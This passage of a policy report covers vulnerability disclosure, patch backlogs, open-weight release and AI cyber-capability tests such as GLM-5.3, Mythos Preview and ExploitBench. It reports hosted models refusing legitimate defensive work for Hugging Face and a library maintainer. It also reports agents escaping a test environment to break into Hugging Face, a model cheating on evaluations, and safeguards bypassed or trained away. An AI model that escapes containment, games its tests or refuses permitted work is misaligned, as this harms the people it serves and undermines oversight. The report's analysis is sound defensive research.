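A deadline can push a software maker to fix a flaw it has been neglecting, but it can't do much to speed up one that is already working as fast as it can. Willison reports that Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying program rclone, said the project received about 20 security reports in its first ten years and more than 40 in a single month in the summer of 2026. The monthly rate had risen about 240-fold. Roughly three-quarters of the reports contained something that needed attention, so he could not ignore them. GitHub also took longer to assign the catalogue numbers that let users look up a flaw, going from two or three days to three to four weeks.

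Some of the serious flaws that Anthropic reported are still undisclosed after more than 90 days. Anthropic is giving their maintainers 30 more days, but Zorz (2026) observes in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that those flaws have already passed a 90-day deadline, three times as long as the new one.

The time it takes to fix flaws matters more for a model that finds them than for any single exploit. Suppose a model finds 60 flaws in a program whose maintainers can fix ten a month. The last patch comes out after six months, and its patch gap begins only then. Under a 30-day deadline, a finder who reported all 60 at once would publish 50 of them before they were fixed. Anthropic tries to avoid this by agreeing on a pace with maintainers before it sends a large batch. A developer that publishes the model's weights can't make such an agreement,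 because it doesn't control how quickly other people search for the same flaws or whether they report them.

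## How much published code and models help attackers and defenders

The fourth premise in the case for publishing is that defenders gain more from proof-of-concept code than attackers do. Seven people told Litchfield that a proof of concept had helped them get a bigger security budget, and one person built the Slammer worm from Litchfield's code. Nobody has found a common scale for comparing bigger budgets with worms, so researchers have measured parts of each side's gain separately.

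### Uplift, capability and misuse

Researchers can estimate uplift, the extra ability a tool gives a person, by giving the tool to some people and withholding it from others. If 30% of the people with a model break into a practice network, compared with 20% of those without it, the uplift is 10 percentage points.

A model's capability is what it can do by itself in a test. A model that breaks into a network 60% of the time may still raise its users' success rate by only 10 percentage points, because they ask the wrong questions or distrust good answers. Similarly, in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), beginners with language models outperformed beginners without them but, on many benchmarks, did worse than the models alone. A capable model also adds little for someone who already has one just as good.

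Observed misuse is the most direct evidence of harm, but it is available only after the harm has occurred and leaves out attackers who hid their tools well.

### Marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argued that the debate about open weights should concern marginal risk. This is the risk that open weights add to what people can already do with hosted models and older technology. They proposed six steps for estimating it:

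1. State who might misuse the model and how.
2. Estimate how much of this harm already happens without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences against it.
4. Show how much an open model adds, given those defences.
5. Consider how easily defenders could deal with the addition.
6. State the assumptions and the uncertainty.

An experiment in which an open model writes a convincing phishing email, for example, covers little more than the first step. Criminals already write such emails, and mail providers already block many of them. Kapoor and colleagues reviewed earlier studies of several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and cloned voices, and found that most skipped some of the steps. They concluded that the research was too limited to show how much open models added to the risk.

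The framework can understate the total increase in risk if people apply it to one release at a time. Suppose five developers publish models in turn, and each model raises a novice's chance of a successful attack by 4 percentage points over the previous one. Every developer can truthfully report a small marginal risk, yet the novice's chance has risen by 20 points. Birch and Cedar, the laboratories that excused their releases by pointing to Alder's, could use the framework in this way. Anyone estimating marginal risk should therefore also compare the newest model with what attackers had at some fixed earlier date.

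### Published exploits and attack tools

The best evidence on how full disclosure affects attacks comes from *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015). The paper uses alerts from intrusion-detection systems that a security company ran for its clients to compare attacks on fully disclosed flaws with attacks on flaws that had gone through limited disclosure. After full disclosure, the first attack came sooner, and attacks spread faster and reached more of the clients. The total number of attacks did not change.

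Attackers therefore seem to have attacked earlier rather than more often. This still does damage, because fewer machines have been patched when the attacks come.

Mitra and Ransbotham also found a larger effect when finders reported many flaws, perhaps because attackers prefer times when security staff are overstretched. If that still holds, the large number of reports in 2026 has made full disclosure more dangerous.

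Their result is limited because an alert records an attempt, which may fail. As in Arora and colleagues' study of patching, the comparison also depends on finders' own choices and can't separate the effect of exploit code from that of a detailed description.

*Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines* (Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2020) examined some 75,000 flaws catalogued between 2013 and 2019 and found that about 4% had public exploit code within a year. An attacker who depended on published code could therefore exploit fairly few flaws, and each newly published exploit added noticeably to that number. The supply of published exploits matters less now that a model can write one overnight.

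Attack tools get more use than single exploits. For *Advanced Pasta Threat* (2020), Paul Litvak of the security company Intezer searched malware samples and reports of attacks for code from 129 openly published tools. He traced the tools to petty criminals, organised gangs and state-backed groups. Few attackers used tools that took real understanding to operate, even when those tools would have been useful.

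State-backed groups are above Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone", since they could have written most of these tools themselves. They used the published ones anyway, presumably because it was less work and because shared code makes its user harder to identify. So even the most capable attackers benefit from published code, though the benefit may be closer to saving time, like Litchfield's 20 minutes, than to gaining a new ability.

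Litvak's map doesn't show which attacks would have failed without the tools. It also misses groups that rewrote the code thoroughly enough to hide its origin. He suggested that authors put unusual values in their code so that defenders can recognise copies. A careful attacker would remove these values, but novices, who gain the most from a published tool, are the least likely to do so.

### What defenders do with the code

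Suppose Ines has published her exploit for the mail server. Companies can use it to test their patches, and security firms can use it to write detection rules, as supporters of publication have long argued. An administrator with 400 unpatched flaws can also move this one to the top of the list.

No study comparable to Mitra and Ransbotham's counts the attacks that publication helps defenders prevent, partly because an attack that never happened triggers no alert. The evidence therefore covers the harms of publication better than its benefits, which is a reason to be cautious about concluding that the harms are larger.

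But defenders could get much of the benefit without public code. One scanner company can turn the exploit into a test for thousands of customers, and a detection rule works for people who have never seen the exploit. The administrator only needs to know that a working exploit exists. Ines could give her code to a few dozen such companies and publish a warning.

Under that arrangement, companies that buy no security products would get less protection, which is the kind of privilege Schneier objected to, and outsiders could not check whether the patch works. Still, the claim that defenders gain more than attackers is much easier to support for code shared among defenders than for code published to everyone.

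### People attempting cyber tasks with and without AI

Researchers can measure uplift (how much a tool improves its users' results) more directly for a model than for a published exploit, because they can decide who gets the model. Meta tested Llama 3 this way in 2024 with 62 of its own staff and found no statistically significant uplift, but that model is now far out of date.

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger trial that the research institute RAND ran for the UK's AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. RAND gave 157 people, from novices to people with technical skills, three series of hacking challenges, and each series made up a complete attack. Half the participants could use leading models of 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

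The models made little measurable difference to how many people completed an attack. Nearly everyone failed the two harder series, with or without AI. On the easiest series, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher for novices with AI than for novices without it, while for technical participants the difference was 5 points. Novices gained most on the first questions, which may mean that they learned the basics from the models or that having AI kept them from giving up.

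An uplift that is not statistically significant may still be large. If 20% of 40 novices completed the series without AI and 38% of another 40 completed it with AI, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from roughly −2 to 38 percentage points. That result would be consistent with both a useless model and one that almost triples the number of novices who succeed.

The participants also used hosted models with safeguards. The models refused requests from half of the people who had AI, and 40% of those people needed at least three further attempts. Someone running open weights with the safeguards removed would not lose time to these refusals.

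In one contest, 958 human-only teams and 120 teams with AI agents attempted 36 challenges over three days, and the teams with agents completed significantly more, according to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that experienced teams gained while less skilled ones did worse. This seems to contradict RAND's tentative evidence that novices gain most. But the teams chose whether to enter with AI, so those that did may have differed in other ways. RAND's trial avoided this problem by using random assignment.

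RAND's result went out of date within months. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (2026), Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues gave the same challenges to the agent Claude Code, using two Anthropic models available in April 2026. It solved each challenge in under an hour, and all of them together for less than $20. The human participants had been given eight hours. The researchers put no real security knowledge in their prompts and stepped in mainly when a process hung.

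No novices took part in this second experiment, so it measured capability rather than uplift. The two are closer, however, when the user no longer has to understand the answers. A chatbot's user has to carry out each step, while an agent's user mostly has to install the agent and describe the goal. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that people without expertise can now do what they could not do in 2025. The exact times and costs should be treated with some caution, because the researchers saw one model use progress that another had already made on the same target.

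Trials of defenders are smaller. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025), Tariq, Singh and colleagues had 58 people look for phishing emails or signs of intrusion. With a language model's help, they raised fewer false alarms about emails and missed fewer intrusions. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) describes a trial in which each participant patches two flaws by hand and two with a model's help, with 30 minutes per flaw. Hidden tests then catch patches that look right but leave the flaw in place.

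Spotting phishing emails and breaking into practice networks are not comparable tasks, so subtracting the uplift on one from the uplift on the other would be meaningless. A better test would put attackers and defenders on the same network, with and without the model. Sperisen and colleagues recommend tests with active defenders, which would come close to this.

### What open models can do by themselves

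Much of the evidence on open weights comes from tests without human participants. Several institutes use ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. According to CAISI, the model receives a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch, and must build the most powerful exploit it can. An attacker is in much the same position during the patch gap. The highest result is arbitrary code execution, meaning the exploit can make the program run any instructions the attacker chooses.

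Other tests use cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must attack in many dependent steps. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on a range that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 scenarios based partly on real incidents, according to Pogorelec's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). The comparison with GPT-6 Astra comes from AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Japan's AI Safety Institute ran ExploitBench on GLM-5.3, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

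| Tester | Open model and test | Result | Closed models for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, ExploitBench | 21% of the points | Mythos Preview: 57% |
| UK AISI and CAISI | Kimi K3, ExploitBench | Arbitrary code execution on 0 of 41 tasks | The most capable: 20 of 41 on average |
| Japan's institute | GLM-5.3, ExploitBench | Arbitrary code execution on 7 of 41 tasks; 52% of the points | Opus 4.8: 33% of the points |
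| UK AISI and CAISI | Kimi K3, 32-step range | 17 steps on average; finished 1 run in 10 | The most capable: 28.5 steps on average |
| Irregular | GLM-5.3, 13 scenarios | Completed 3 at least once | GPT-6 Astra: 9 of 10 in a similar test |

Kimi K3's zero stopped being reassuring in August, when Z.ai launched GLM-5.3. The new model's cyber capability was a large jump, and Z.ai writes in *GLM-5.3* that it "developed faster than we expected". A developer that cannot predict what training will produce has to measure marginal risk again for each model.

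A low test score can understate what a model can do. Japan's institute first gave GLM-5.3 an average of 0.61 out of 16, well below its predecessor's 2.80. The logs showed that the model had submitted nothing for scoring on 32 of the 41 tasks. After the institute changed three settings in the software connecting the model to the test, the average rose to 8.34. An attacker with the weights can keep adjusting such settings for as long as they like. The institute therefore warns against assuming a model lacks a capability just because one test failed to find it.

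A model's score on a cyber range also depends on the budget for the test. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that models got further on its ranges the more computing they could use, with no sign of levelling off. The Japanese test of GLM-5.3 cost an estimated $679, or about $17 per task. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a full-length attempt at the 32-step range cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's model did not get as far, but its user could make 70 attempts for the price of one with Opus.

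High scores can also overstate a model's ability. Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and found that GLM-5.3's memory of code from its training had contributed to about 80% of the successful searches Irregular reviewed. ExploitBench uses published flaws, so a model may have seen the patch or even an exploit during training. It also tests V8 alone, without the sandbox that contains an attack in a real browser, so arbitrary code execution in the test falls far short of control of someone's computer.

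Ranges are also artificial in some ways. The one Kimi K3 finished had no active defenders, did not penalise the model for setting off alarms, and contained a route that its designers had planted. The best closed models no longer need such a route. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, December 2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra, beat AISI's most difficult range. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes that range as a hardened network with no planted route. If open models keep following closed ones, attackers will eventually be able to download a model with similar abilities. CAISI estimates that GLM-5.3 trails closed models by about four months, while *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) estimates six to seven.

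The closed models' scores in these tables also understate how important open models are to attackers. CAISI turned off the closed models' outer safeguards to measure their maximum capability. Ordinary attackers do not have access to those versions, and they cannot get Mythos Preview at all. The relevant comparison for them is between an open model and what a hosted model will still do for an unknown user whose requests look suspicious.

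In tests by Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts and Mythos in 14%, according to AsiaOne. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, written for Anthropic, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) conclude that the release of GLM-5.3 significantly increased what malicious actors can do, partly because users can easily get round its safeguards, but that defenders can benefit from it too.

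### Misuse and defence outside the laboratory

Recorded misuse is less dramatic than the test results. In June 2026, soon after GLM-5.2 came out, users of Russian-language hacking forums were discussing how easily they could get it to help them. But Jason Baker, a consultant at GuidePoint Security, said in Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* that many of the AI-written exploits researchers had found in real attacks "just aren't that good right now". Research presented around the Black Hat conference that August found that AI was making familiar attacks faster and more numerous without replacing them, according to THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026).

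According to an August Axios report, the security company Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. An open-source agent can run on a hosted model, so the attack may not have involved open weights. Japan's institute mentions reports of attackers who installed an open model on cloud computers they had hijacked, which would give them the rack of expensive chips that a model of this size needs.

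Investigators are also likely to undercount misuse of open weights compared with misuse of hosted models. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe points out that a provider keeps logs, so an attacker who uses a hosted model risks exposing their methods and targets. He thinks this risk had held attackers back, and that GLM-5.2 removed it. If he is right, misuse would become both more common and harder to detect, so a low number of reported incidents would be poor evidence that open weights are safe.

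Published models have also helped defenders. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* recounts that in the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' ability to write exploits when the agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face turned to leading American models for help with its investigation, but their safeguards blocked its requests, so it used GLM-5.2. Similarly, Claude declined to examine Madhavapeddy's own library, cohttp, but DeepSeek's model agreed.

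Open weights also let a company run the model on its own computers, which helps when it has source code or logs that it cannot send outside, as eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* notes. The company then has to do its own monitoring and access control.

How strongly this supports releasing weights depends on what other help the defender could have had. Hugging Face's problem was a refusal, and a provider that recognised the company as the victim of a break-in could have lifted it for that account. But an open model was what worked on the day. Small projects unknown to providers would probably wait longest for such an exception, and they are also the least able to pay for help.

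The largest defensive results so far did not require open weights. Z.ai counts more than 2,400 flaws found by its GLM models, over 1,000 of them rated high or critical in severity. It announced the total before it released GLM-5.3's weights, so much of it could have come from Z.ai's own searches. Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 flaws with Mythos Preview, whose weights Anthropic has not released. Both developers have a product to promote, and their figures count flaws found, many of which still need a patch. Still, the figures show that a model can be very useful to defenders while its developer keeps control of it.

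Consistent with this evidence, Saxe argues that defenders and their vendors should have much wider access to the best hosted models, even if some attackers also gain access, because providers can monitor those attackers. His argument depends on that monitoring, so it does not support publishing weights.

### The cost of checking everything

Attackers and defenders would not necessarily benefit equally from the same model. *Tipping the Scales* (2025) argues that AI may favour attackers if the best results continue to need a lot of computing, because a defender has to pay to check everything while an attacker can choose a few targets.

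Suppose a company runs 500 programs and can afford to have a model check and repair 400 of them. An attacker with the same model can afford to examine only ten, picked at random. If the model can find a usable flaw in any unchecked program, the attacker has about a 90% chance of finding at least one. If the company checks 490 programs, that chance falls to about 18%. Most of the protection comes from checking the last programs, which a company with a limited budget is likely to leave out.

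The company doesn't have to check all 500 programs alone. If 450 of them are ordinary products that thousands of other customers also run, each product's maker can check it once and send everyone the patch. This lets defenders share the work of searching without a similar reduction in attackers' work, although customers still have to install the patch. The company wrote the other 50 for itself, so nobody else will check them.

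## Delayed release, and what can be corrected afterwards

Developers who delay a model's release hope to give defenders a head start, which is time to use a capability before attackers have an equal one. A company with early access can search its own programs for vulnerabilities before attackers can search them equally well. This head start resembles the disclosure window that a finder gives a software maker, but it has to cover more work.

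### What a head start has to cover

When Ines reported the Larkpage flaw, the company knew what to fix and when she would publish. When a developer gives defenders early access to a model, the flaws have yet to be found. The developer also can't decide how long the head start lasts, because it ends when attackers get an equally capable model, perhaps from a competitor whose plans the developer doesn't know.

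A head start can therefore serve as a disclosure window only if it gives defenders enough time to search their software, confirm the model's findings, write patches and get users to install them. Suppose Larkpage's maker had received the model on day 0, found the flaw on day 20 and spent ten days confirming it. If the patch then took 47 days, as it did after Ines's report, it would have come out on day 77. The photographer, who took 14 days to install it, would have been safe on day 91, and the dental practice, which took 83 days, on day 160. A head start of 143 days would have protected the photographer but left the practice exposed for 17 days.

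A shorter head start can still help. Each patch that users install in time leaves attackers one fewer flaw to exploit, if the attackers' model would have found that flaw too. The recent rise in duplicate reports suggests that it often would. The best measure of a delay would be the share of those flaws that users have patched by the time it ends. Nobody can observe that share directly, but Anthropic has published enough about Claude Mythos Preview to estimate it roughly for open-source software.

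### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave about 50 partners access through Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, says the model was not released more widely because no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. Anthropic expected other companies to have similar models soon.

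By the time of the update, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their software. Several said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model.

In June, Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, many in industries such as power, water and health care. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a major attack on most partners could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic also thought hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals, roughly a thousand times as many as it had let in, would eventually need access to the most advanced tools.

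Outsiders can't easily tell how many of their 10,000 flaws the partners have fixed. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can patch their own software quietly, and that those patches don't appear in Anthropic's public ledger. Mozilla's 271 fixes show that at least one partner worked quickly. Firefox updates itself by default, so most of its users would have received the fixes soon afterwards.

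### How many open-source flaws were fixed

Anthropic has published better figures for its own search of open-source software, which covered more than 1,000 projects by May. Its models first produce a list of possible flaws. One of six outside security firms then tries to reproduce each one, judges how serious it is and writes a report for the maintainer. Anthropic sends its findings without this check to maintainers who ask for everything at once. By 22 May, it had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 patches. The later figures come from Anthropic's dashboard for tracking its reports.

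| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

Between those dates, maintainers patched about 3.2 flaws a day while Anthropic reported about 21 a day. On 2 November, 4,458 reported flaws had no known patch. At 3.2 a day, maintainers would need nearly four years to fix them, even if Anthropic reported no more flaws.

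The true figure is probably lower. Anthropic may miss some patches that maintainers release without an announcement, and it sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside check, so some describe flaws that don't exist. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. He had examined 34 by early November and concluded that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were of low severity, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). If the unchecked reports were wrong at the same rate, maintainers would still need more than two years.

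In May, Anthropic reported that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took an average of two weeks to patch. That average leaves out flaws still waiting for a patch, so it can make patching look faster than it is. By then, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them. For example, a maintainer might receive ten reports on the same day, patch one after 10 days and another after 18, and still have eight unpatched on day 45. The average for completed repairs would be two weeks, though the other eight flaws would already have waited more than three times as long.

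Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches in May: most reports were recent, it was probably undercounting patches, and maintainers were overloaded. Some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly. The first reason was much weaker by November, when some serious reports were more than 90 days old and still unpublished.

### The dispute over the count

Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, reports a much lower count of fixes. He says maintainers had fixed only 217 flaws by 2 November, 15 more than in early September, and VulnCheck calls the result "a staggering failure". Cornelißen compared the two counts and found that both came from Anthropic. The 217 are the flaws marked "fixed" in the ledger, while the 629 include every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report.

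The larger number is the better guide to how many flaws maintainers have fixed. It can still overstate how safe users are, since a released patch may not be widely installed, as Anthropic warns on its dashboard. Installation is the last step a head start has to cover, and nobody has published a figure for it. Users of open-source libraries often depend on another company to put the new version into its product.

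VulnCheck also counted 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic and found evidence that attackers had used only two of them. Attackers never use most flaws, whoever finds them, and the number would also be low if a head start had let maintainers fix flaws in time. Because the count doesn't separate these two cases, it doesn't establish Garrity's view that Anthropic exaggerated the danger.

Garrity's complaint about the burden on maintainers is harder to dismiss. Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of its findings as high or critical, while maintainers gave that rating to 51.3%. If nearly every report is rated high or critical, a maintainer can't use the rating to decide what to fix first. Since 26 October, curl has accepted reports of low and medium severity only as public posts, because so many reports were arriving. The project therefore now requires full disclosure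 of its less serious flaws, whoever finds them.

Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic expected people to take its word for the rest. Anthropic's ledger partly answers the second complaint. For each flaw that is still secret, Anthropic publishes a hash, a short code computed from the flaw's description that doesn't reveal it. Once the description is published, anyone can recompute the hash and check that the description hasn't changed. This makes it hard for Anthropic to invent a flaw later and claim it was on the list. The hash doesn't show that the flaw is real or serious, and the dates in the ledger come from Anthropic's own records.

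### Why some repairs were much faster

Companies that searched their own code patched flaws much faster than open-source maintainers who received reports from outside. In three weeks, customers of Claude Security, a tool for scanning a company's programs, patched more than 2,100 flaws using a less capable model than Mythos Preview. Open-source maintainers are known to have patched less than a third as many in seven months. Anthropic attributes the difference to the companies fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and go through coordinated disclosure.

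The share of flaws that get fixed may also depend on how much checking is done before they are reported. Cornelißen runs a small programme that searches open-source projects with AI and checks every finding before reporting it. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. He has a stake in the comparison, and 120 reports are far easier to handle than 5,000. Still, the comparison suggests that a developer wastes a head start if it produces reports faster than maintainers can act on them.

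A developer can help with this by sending fewer reports, each with a tested patch. Anthropic tries to include patches, but in October it also launched a scanner that sends unchecked findings to maintainers who ask for them. This gets reports out sooner but leaves more checking to volunteers.

### When the head start ended

For at most 143 days, Mythos Preview's users were the only people with a model of roughly its ability. On 28 August 2026, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which had come close to Mythos Preview in Anthropic's test of how often each model produced a working attack. Fasano and colleagues write that Anthropic had wanted to give defenders a head start before malicious actors had similar models, but that "those models have now arrived."

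On 2 June Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, but GLM-5.3's weights were already public after 87 days. A single set of open weights is enough to end a head start, even though one model from one company doesn't prove the forecast wrong.

The head start may have been shorter than 143 days, because other tools could already do some of the same work. In June, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that researchers could find many of the same bugs without Mythos, and that the security company Aisle claimed to have outperformed it in several tests. Schneier denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. These objections apply less to exploiting flaws, at which Mythos Preview was well ahead of earlier models.

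Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 202 flaws marked as fixed on 8 September, which is probably too low because of how the ledger counts them. Anthropic's broader count reached 629 only in November. By the end of August, when attackers could first download a comparable model, maintainers had therefore probably patched between 200 and 600 of the flaws Anthropic had reported. Anthropic's model had found an estimated 3,900 serious flaws and many thousands of lesser ones by May.

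So for most of the open-source flaws it uncovered, Project Glasswing did not achieve the purpose of a disclosure window. The partners who could patch their own software probably did much better. A few hundred repairs in widely used programs are also valuable, since one flaw in such a program can expose millions of computers. One patched flaw was in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use, and would have let an attacker set up a convincing copy of a bank's website.

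### Two weeks for GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks. The company wanted time to test and strengthen its safeguards because the model's abilities had grown faster than expected. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that Z.ai at first limited the most sensitive functions to selected partners and verified users, under a "trusted access" programme.

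According to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying the release of weights. The researcher took Z.ai's delay as a sign that Chinese developers were becoming more sophisticated about such risks. The article also reports that Z.ai added a system to screen risky requests, another to monitor the model's work, and extra training to teach the model to refuse malicious tasks.

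Only the training is part of the weights. The screening and monitoring run alongside the model on Z.ai's computers, and someone who downloads the weights can leave them out. The two weeks therefore did more to protect Z.ai's own service than to limit what people could do with the published model. In tests by Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

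As a head start for defenders, two weeks was very short.

| Period | Days |
|---|---|
| Z.ai's delay before publishing GLM-5.3's weights | 14 |
| Average repair of a serious flaw, among those patched by May | 14 |
| Anthropic's disclosure window for serious flaws from January 2027 | 30 |
| Project Zero's present disclosure window | 90 |
| From Mythos Preview's announcement to GLM-5.3's weights | 143 |
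| From early access to the dental practice's installation, in the Larkpage example | 160 |

Even by Anthropic's optimistic average, patching a flaw takes two weeks, which is as long as Z.ai's delay. A partner that found a flaw on the first day would have released the patch on the last, leaving users no time to install it. During the delay, open-source maintainers fixed about 45 of the flaws Anthropic had reported, at a rate of 3.2 a day, but they would have fixed those anyway.

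Z.ai might fairly reply that the delay was for testing, and that its models had been finding flaws for some time before GLM-5.3. The article *GLM-5.3*, from the German site KIberblick, concludes that outsiders can't judge what the two weeks achieved. But how a developer uses a delay before releasing weights matters, because users can remove the safeguards once they have the files, while a patch keeps protecting people. A developer with two weeks to spare would probably do more good by helping its partners finish repairs than by improving the model's refusals.

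Neither company tied its release to the repairs. Z.ai set a date, and Anthropic said it would release models of this class once it had much stronger safeguards. In coordinated disclosure, a finder usually waits for a patch and sets a deadline in case none comes. A developer could similarly ask its partners how many of the serious flaws they had fixed, and publish the weights once they had fixed an agreed share or after a fixed number of months. This would give defenders a reason to hurry, but it would work only if no competitor released a comparable model first.

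### Access without an end date

OpenAI also has a model for defenders, GPT-5.5-Cyber. In June 2026 OpenAI made it more capable and less likely to refuse requests, and Axios reported that it beat Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 on key benchmarks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out that OpenAI's and Anthropic's registration requirements, unlike Z.ai's restriction, have no end date.

Anthropic has gradually opened its arrangement to more users. Alongside Project Glasswing, it ran a Cyber Verification Program that let security professionals use its public models without some of the usual safeguards. In October it merged the two into three levels of access, according to Todd in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*. The change lets vetted professionals test the company's most powerful models with fewer safeguards, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic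 Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026).

Vetted access can still help defenders after attackers have a comparable open model, because it removes the refusals that stopped Hugging Face and Madhavapeddy from investigating their own systems. But it gives defenders a head start only while the hosted model is better than anything attackers can download. To keep that lead, Anthropic and OpenAI must continually give defenders newer models.

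The more people have access to a model, the more likely it is that one of them will misuse it. Suppose each organisation has a one in a thousand chance each year of employing someone who uses the model for an attack. With 200 organisations, the chance of at least one case in a given year is about 18%. With 100,000, the expected number is 100 a year. A provider can detect some of these people and close their accounts, so wide access to a hosted model is much less dangerous than publishing its weights. But a developer can't give a model to everyone who needs it for defence and also keep it from every attacker.

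### Changing or withdrawing a hosted model

After release, the provider of a hosted model can still tighten safeguards that let attackers through and relax safeguards that hinder defenders, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5-Cyber.

Governments can use the same control. In June 2026, according to Anthropic, the US government used its export control powers to cut off everyone's access to the company's models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Access to Fable had evidently resumed by August, when someone used a version of it to find the cohttp flaw that Madhavapeddy repaired. The government could give this order to one company and expect it to take effect at once. An order to suspend access to GLM-5.3 would have to reach everyone who had downloaded the weights, including people in other countries who would not obey it.

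This makes hosted access unreliable for defenders as well. A hospital that uses a hosted model to check its software could lose access because of a decision that has nothing to do with the hospital. A company that has downloaded open weights can keep using them whatever the developer or a government decides.

When a provider withdraws a hosted model, attackers keep any exploits they have saved. But if the provider discovers misuse after a month, it can use its logs to see which programs the attacker was studying and warn the programs' developers.

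### Licences for open weights

Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used GLM-5.3 after it published the weights, Axios reported. The main control it kept was the licence. KIberblick describes this as similar to the MIT licence, a short and very permissive licence used by many open-source projects, with one added condition. A company must pass a security review by Z.ai before any commercial use if it lets customers run or fine-tune models on its computers and earns more than $10 billion in twelve consecutive months, counting its affiliates. Z.ai decides what the review covers and how to conduct it.

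The condition applies to very few companies, chiefly the largest cloud providers. It still has some use, because GLM-5.3 has about 753 billion parameters and most people would have to rent computers to run it. The full files take up about 1,500 gigabytes. A compressed version of 467 gigabytes just fits on a desktop computer that costs a little over €10,000, and the smallest version, at 217 gigabytes, gives noticeably worse answers. If most users rent, the companies they rent from can refuse suspicious customers and keep logs, much as Z.ai can on its own service.

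But the condition doesn't apply to smaller providers, so an attacker can go to one of those, or use stolen computing power. A criminal willing to break into a company won't be deterred by licence terms. Z.ai also released a smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, with 320 billion parameters, under the ordinary MIT licence. Whatever the condition's value for security, it could give Z.ai some influence over its largest potential competitors.

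### Can safeguards survive in open weights?

The other possibility is to build safeguards that users cannot easily remove. Developers usually train a finished model to refuse harmful requests. The model is still able to fulfil them, and a modest amount of further training can remove the refusals, as researchers showed with Llama 2-Chat.

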